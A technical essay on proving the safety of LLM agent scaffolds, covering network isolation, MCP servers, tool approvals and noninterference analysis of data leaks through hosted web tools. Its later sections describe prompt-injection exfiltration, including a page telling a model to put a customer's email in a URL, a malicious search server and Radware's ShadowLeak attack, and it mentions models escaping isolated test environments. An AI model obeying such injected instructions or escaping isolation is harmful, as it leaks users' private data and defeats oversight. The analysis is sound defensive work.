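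OpenAI's API rejects a container request that names a domain outside the administrator's list. A proof covering every scaffold in the organisation can therefore use that list instead of each program's settings, as long as nobody extends the list later.

In OpenAI's Agents API, where OpenAI runs the whole agent session, each entry in the list of allowed sites is an exact host name. Subdomains and redirect destinations need separate entries. The same list can therefore allow fewer sites there than in Anthropic's web tools.

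A domain list limits where requests go, but not what they do there. Anthropic says this of its coding agent, Claude Code, whose network filter checks the domain but not the rest of the traffic. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a stricter option for its coding agent, Codex, which can limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods meant for reading. The network policy for OpenAI's API containers lists domains and keys but has no field for methods. Even if requests were limited to the reading methods, the proof would have to assume that reading a page changes nothing.

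A filter also applies only to the tool it belongs to. Anthropic notes that in Claude Code, the list of allowed domains for shell commands doesn't limit the separate tool for fetching web pages. A proof about network access therefore has to cover every tool that can reach the network.

### Containers without network access

If a container has no network access, the proof can assume that code run in the container changes only the files inside it and any output that the provider saves elsewhere. Containers in Anthropic's API and OpenAI's Responses API start without network access, but those in OpenAI's Agents API have outbound access by default. A developer who moves a scaffold from the Responses API to the Agents API must set `network.access` to `disabled` for the assumption to hold.

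This setting doesn't limit other tools in the request, such as a payments connector. The assumption also depends on the provider's isolation working. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed several incidents in which models reached external systems from supposedly isolated test and training environments. The incidents show that isolation can fail even when specialists set it up, so a proof should list working isolation as an assumption. They don't show a fault in the containers that customers use through an API, which were not involved.

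### Sending calls through the developer's own server

A shop can run its own MCP server between the model and the payment company. The tools still count as hosted for the proof, because the provider contacts the server during the model call without going through the scaffold. But the verifier can analyse the code that makes the change. The server can enforce the 100-euro limit and use one idempotency key per order, without sharing the payment company's key.

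The server can also limit a call to one order. The scaffold would create a temporary token for each complaint, and the server would look up the order from the token instead of accepting an order number from the model. A call about order 5512 could then refund only that order, a frame condition that an ordinary payments connector can't guarantee.

The server should take the order from the token because the model writes the tool's arguments. The 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, and a server that needs to remember something between calls now issues an identifier, which the model sends back as an ordinary argument. If the model has seen identifiers for two orders, it can send the wrong one.

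The scaffold's author still has to prove that the server's code is correct, including when several calls arrive at the same time. Since Anthropic's connector requires a public address, a server used with it must also reject unauthorized requests.

### Replacing hosted tools with client-run ones

The shop can also handle the tool calls in its own program instead of leaving them to the provider. Anthropic's client libraries can convert an MCP server's tools into client-run tools, so that the developer's program connects to the server. OpenAI's shell tool has a local mode, in which the API returns the model's commands and the developer's code runs them.

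The return-only abstraction is then sound for the model call. The havoc of the world state moves to the line where the scaffold runs the tool:

```
s, req := call_model(complaint)       // changes only s and req
if req != none and allowed(req):
    result := run_tool(req)           // havoc what this tool can write
```

Between these two steps, the scaffold can check the arguments and read the refund total again. The tool is also known before it runs, so the proof can limit the havoc to that tool's frame. If the tool is on another company's server, its code is still unknown, and the proof still needs an assumption about what it changes.

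Client-run tools add API calls and delay, and they help only if the scaffold checks the requests. Anthropic's tool runner executes converted tools automatically. For the local shell, OpenAI recommends inspecting each command, requiring approval for destructive ones and running them in a sandbox. But the approval function in its sample code is a placeholder that approves every command unless the developer replaces it.

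If a developer replaces Anthropic's code execution tool with a local shell but keeps the current web search tool, the request still has a hosted container. Anthropic warns that the model may then use the wrong environment or act as if files in one were available in the other.

### Settings and their assumptions

| Setting | Assumption it supports | Whom the proof trusts | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
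| No hosted tools | The model call leaves the world state unchanged | The scaffold's author, who must know every place that tools can come from | Anything that other people or earlier calls change |
| List of allowed tools | Only the listed tools run | The provider, and the operator for what each tool does | Anything those tools can do with any arguments |
| Read-only filter | Tools with the label write nothing | The server's operator | Anything a wrongly labelled tool writes |
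| Approval of MCP calls | No call runs until the scaffold accepts its arguments | The provider, and the operator for what an approved call does | The effects of approved calls and of tools without an approval step |
| Domain filter | The tool contacts only the listed sites | The provider and the owners of those sites | Anything on the listed sites, or anything other tools can reach |
| Container without network access | Code changes only the container and its saved output | The provider's isolation | Files in the container, saved output, and anything other tools can reach |
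| Narrow credential | The service refuses writes outside the permission | The company that issued the token | Anything the permission covers, or the server can change with its own credentials |
| Developer's own MCP server | Every change follows code that the verifier can analyse | The developer and the payment company | Anything that code allows, at any time during the call |
| Client-run tools | Only the text changes until the scaffold runs a tool | The scaffold's author, and the operator of any remote tool | The effects of each tool that the scaffold runs |

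## Is information sent out by a hosted tool a change of state?

A web search doesn't change the shop's refund records, but it does show the search company what the model searched for. If the query contained a customer's address, the company now has it, and the shop can't undo that the way it might reverse a refund. The proofs so far don't cover this, because they concern values such as a refund total, and the scaffold will never read the search company's logs.

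Suppose a shop promises not to pass customers' addresses to anyone except its model provider, and runs this program:

```
s := call_model("Find a parcel shop near " + address)    // web search on
show(s)
```

The promise has to exempt the provider, because it receives the whole prompt even when the request includes no tools. Anyone else who might receive the address is an outsider, including the search company, the owner of a site the model opens, and the operator of a remote server.

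Moving the same two lines to another cloud can add or remove an outsider that receives data. For OpenAI models on Azure, web search uses a Bing service, and Microsoft notes that its Data Protection Addendum doesn't apply to data sent there. AWS answers searches from its own index by default, and says no request data leaves its boundary for retrieval.

### What a havoc leaves out

Strictly speaking, the disclosure changes the world state, because it adds a line to the search company's log that somebody may read. But a havoc represents this change badly. Suppose the proof adds a variable `log` for everything outsiders have received, and represents the call as `havoc s, log`. The assertion that `log` doesn't contain the address fails, as it should, but it would also fail for a call that only asks about the weather in Paris, since an arbitrary log might contain any address. The assertion is also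 too narrow, because a query that spelled the address backwards would disclose it without containing it.

The important question is whether the log depends on the address. The verifier could test this by checking whether the set of possible logs is the same for every address. With a havoc, the set is always the same, because a havoc allows every log for every address. The verifier would therefore accept the two-line program even if the real model copied the address into each query.

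The world-havoc abstraction is sound for safety properties because the runs it adds can only make such a property harder to prove. But those runs can also make two different sets of logs equal, so the abstraction is unsound for this question.

The model of the call needs one more piece, an event that outsiders can see and that may depend on anything the language model could read:

```
s := reply(prompt, reach, k)
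emit event(prompt, reach, k)
```

Here `reach` is everything the hosted tools can read, from web pages to a mailbox or a memory store, and `k` is the random choices made during the call. Nobody knows the functions `reply` and `event`, so the proof must hold whatever they are. An event may be a list of search queries and page requests, or an empty list if the model doesn't use its tools.

### Comparing two runs

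We can now state the shop's promise as a property called noninterference, which means outsiders see the same thing whatever the secret is. We check it by comparing two runs that differ only in the customer's address and requiring their events to be equal.

We cannot tell from a single run where the information in a query came from. If the search company receives "parcel shop near 12 Mill Lane", the address may have come from the customer's record or from an example in the shop's public instructions. To tell which, we have to ask what the company would have received if the customer had lived elsewhere.

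The comparison also detects disclosures that don't mention the secret. Garby and colleagues, whose noninterference theorem covers tools written inside their calculus, give the example of a program that sends an email only if an account balance is above a threshold. The recipient learns something about the balance even if the email doesn't mention it. With OpenAI's web search, the model decides whether to search, and that decision may depend on the secret.

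A verifier that can only check assertions can still compare two runs if the author puts two copies of the program side by side:

```
p1 := "Find a parcel shop near " + a1
p2 := "Find a parcel shop near " + a2
assert(event(p1, reach, k) == event(p2, reach, k))
```

The assertion fails because `event` might copy the prompt. If the scaffold sends only the customer's town, the prompts are equal for any two addresses in the same town. A function given equal inputs returns equal results, so the assertion holds, and the proof shows that outsiders learn nothing about the address beyond the town.

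The table compares the possible proofs for a call that has the address in its prompt and for one that cannot read the address anywhere:

| How the proof represents disclosure | Address in the prompt | Address out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Return-only: `log` never changes | Accepts, wrongly | Accepts |
| World-havoc, asserting that `log` lacks the address | Rejects | Rejects, a false alarm |
| World-havoc, comparing the sets of possible logs | Accepts, wrongly | Accepts |
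| An event that depends on the call's inputs, comparing two runs | Rejects | Accepts |

The proof about the town also needs `reach` to be the same in both runs, which is easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a user who once mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco. When that user asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may use saved memories to write the query and search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". No attacker is involved, and the user's question contains neither fact. The example is from the ChatGPT app, but a scaffold that combined a memory store with web search would have the same problem.

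A query may also contain more than the relevant words. In late 2025, according to heise's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console*, the consultant Jason Packer found about 200 entries resembling ChatGPT prompts, some very personal, in a tool that shows site owners which Google searches led to their pages. He suspects that ChatGPT was sending entire prompts to Google instead of short queries. OpenAI didn't confirm this, but said it had fixed an error that affected how a small number of search queries were routed. A proof covers such an error if it lets the event depend on the whole prompt.

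The tool-call record may not show what went out. According to OpenAI, the entry for a search "usually (but not always)" includes the queries.

### An email address in a URL

A tool can disclose a secret even if it has no permission to change anything. In an example from OpenAI, a model can read a company's customer database and open web pages. A hostile page contains instructions to look up a customer and put her email address in a URL. When the model fetches that URL, the address goes to whoever runs the site, even though the database tool is read-only.

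The attacker can then read her email address in the site's log, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns that publishers may keep whatever a URL contained, even if the customer has arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing.

This request is harmless by the tests of the earlier proofs, because its frame contains only other people's logs and the customer database does not change. A read-only permission prevents changes to the database, but it does not limit where the model sends what it has read.

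OpenAI treats reading as safer in its settings. Its deep research models, which search many sources to write long reports, work only with MCP servers that offer a search tool and a fetch tool, and the developer must switch approvals off. OpenAI's *Deep research* explains that both actions are read-only, so human review adds less value. That is reasonable for changes to the server's data, but the same guide warns that a malicious server could return no search results and a request to include all the customer's details in the next search. If the model complied, the server's operator would receive the details as an ordinary search argument.

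### Are two requests enough?

For work that needs both public and private information, OpenAI advises splitting it in two. The first request has only web search and collects the public facts. The second receives those facts and has only the internal customer database:

```
facts := call_model(question)                   // web search only
s := call_model(facts + customer_question)      // customer database only
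```

To test this, we can compare two runs with different customer records. In the first call, the records are not in the prompt and the tools can't access them, so the search company receives the same queries in both runs. The second call reads the records, but its only tool contacts the shop's own database, so no outsider receives anything. Both calls satisfy noninterference even if a web page is hostile, because information can flow from the web into the private request but not back.

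The argument depends on `question` not coming from the records. Suppose the shop wants news about a business customer and takes the company's name from its database. Outsiders then learn from the search that somebody at the shop is interested in that company. The shop may consider this acceptable, but it has to say so in the property, just as the earlier proof allowed outsiders to learn the town.

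The order also matters and is easy to reverse by accident. If the model's answer in `s` leads to a follow-up question with web search enabled, the new prompt may contain the customer's details. A loop over many customers has the same flaw if each round continues the previous conversation, because the second round's first request can include the first customer's records. A shared memory store or container could carry the details in the same way. The requests with web search therefore need a conversation and storage that the private requests never write to.

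Sometimes the model must see private data before it searches, for example when it must read a complaint to know what to look up. For such cases, OpenAI suggests that developers consider a monitor, such as a second language model that judges whether each tool call would leak data. A monitor may stop many leaks, but a proof can't rely on it, just as it can't rely on Anthropic's `auto` policy. The scaffold could instead choose the search from a fixed list, such as one query for each product the shop sells, so that outsiders would learn at most which query it chose.

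Even with the right order, the second line of the original program can undo the separation. The reply may contain a link or image URL that includes the customer's email address. If `show(s)` displays the reply in a browser, the browser may load the image and send the email address to the site that hosts it. This disclosure comes from the shop's own computer after both model calls have ended, so a proof needs an event at `show(s)` too. OpenAI recommends screening links before anyone opens them. A scaffold that removes links and images and displays only plain text is a firmer basis for a proof than screening.

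The split keeps the customer's records secret but doesn't make the answer trustworthy. A hostile instruction from a web page can remain in `facts` and distort the answer to the second request. If a developer later adds another company's MCP server to that request, the instruction can also cause the records to leak. Reducing `facts` to a few fields with a fixed format, such as a date and a price, leaves less room for instructions.

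### A leak from the provider's servers

In 2025, the security company Radware showed that a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which can browse the web and read a user's Gmail account, allowed this kind of leak. An attacker could send the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked for a report on the inbox, the agent could follow those instructions and send private data to the attacker, without the user clicking on anything.

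Radware's *ShadowLeak* contrasts this attack with earlier ones, in which the user's own device leaked the data by loading an image. In this attack the data left directly from OpenAI's cloud, so security software on the user's device or the employer's network couldn't detect it. Likewise, a shop that monitored all the traffic from its scaffold would see an encrypted request to the provider and a response, but not the web request that the provider made in between.

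According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI said by early August that the flaw was fixed, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware saw no sign that anyone had exploited it in practice. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes what appears to be the same attack and reports that, in testing, it worked 50% of the time with one particular user request.

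OpenAI analyses such attacks in terms of a source, through which an attacker can influence the model, and a sink, an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the hostile text and the private data were both in the inbox, so keeping web pages away from the agent would not have removed the source. Separate requests could still have helped by removing the sink, because an agent that reads the inbox but cannot browse has no way to send the data out during the call.

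### Limiting the URLs a tool can open

OpenAI has since described a defence for ChatGPT that checks the full URL before the agent opens it automatically. The agent may open the URL if an independent web index, which has no access to users' conversations, has already recorded it. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site or the user has to confirm. OpenAI considers this stronger than a list of trusted domains, because a trusted site may redirect the agent elsewhere.

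The check makes it much harder to put an email address into a URL, but the choice of URL can still depend on a secret. If a model may open any of 1,000 public pages, the pages' owner may be able to tell from its choice which of 1,000 customers the request concerns. Anthropic's fetch tool had a similar weakness, although its rules kept Claude from composing URLs. Willison (2026) reports that a researcher used the choice among permitted links to obtain a user's name, home city and employer, and that Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

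A developer can also limit which outsiders receive information. On OpenAI's API, setting `external_web_access` to `false` restricts web search to cached or indexed results, so the model's searches shouldn't visit live sites or send information to their owners. Whoever answers the search still receives the query. The newer `web_search` tool supports this setting, but the older `web_search_preview` ignores it and keeps live access.
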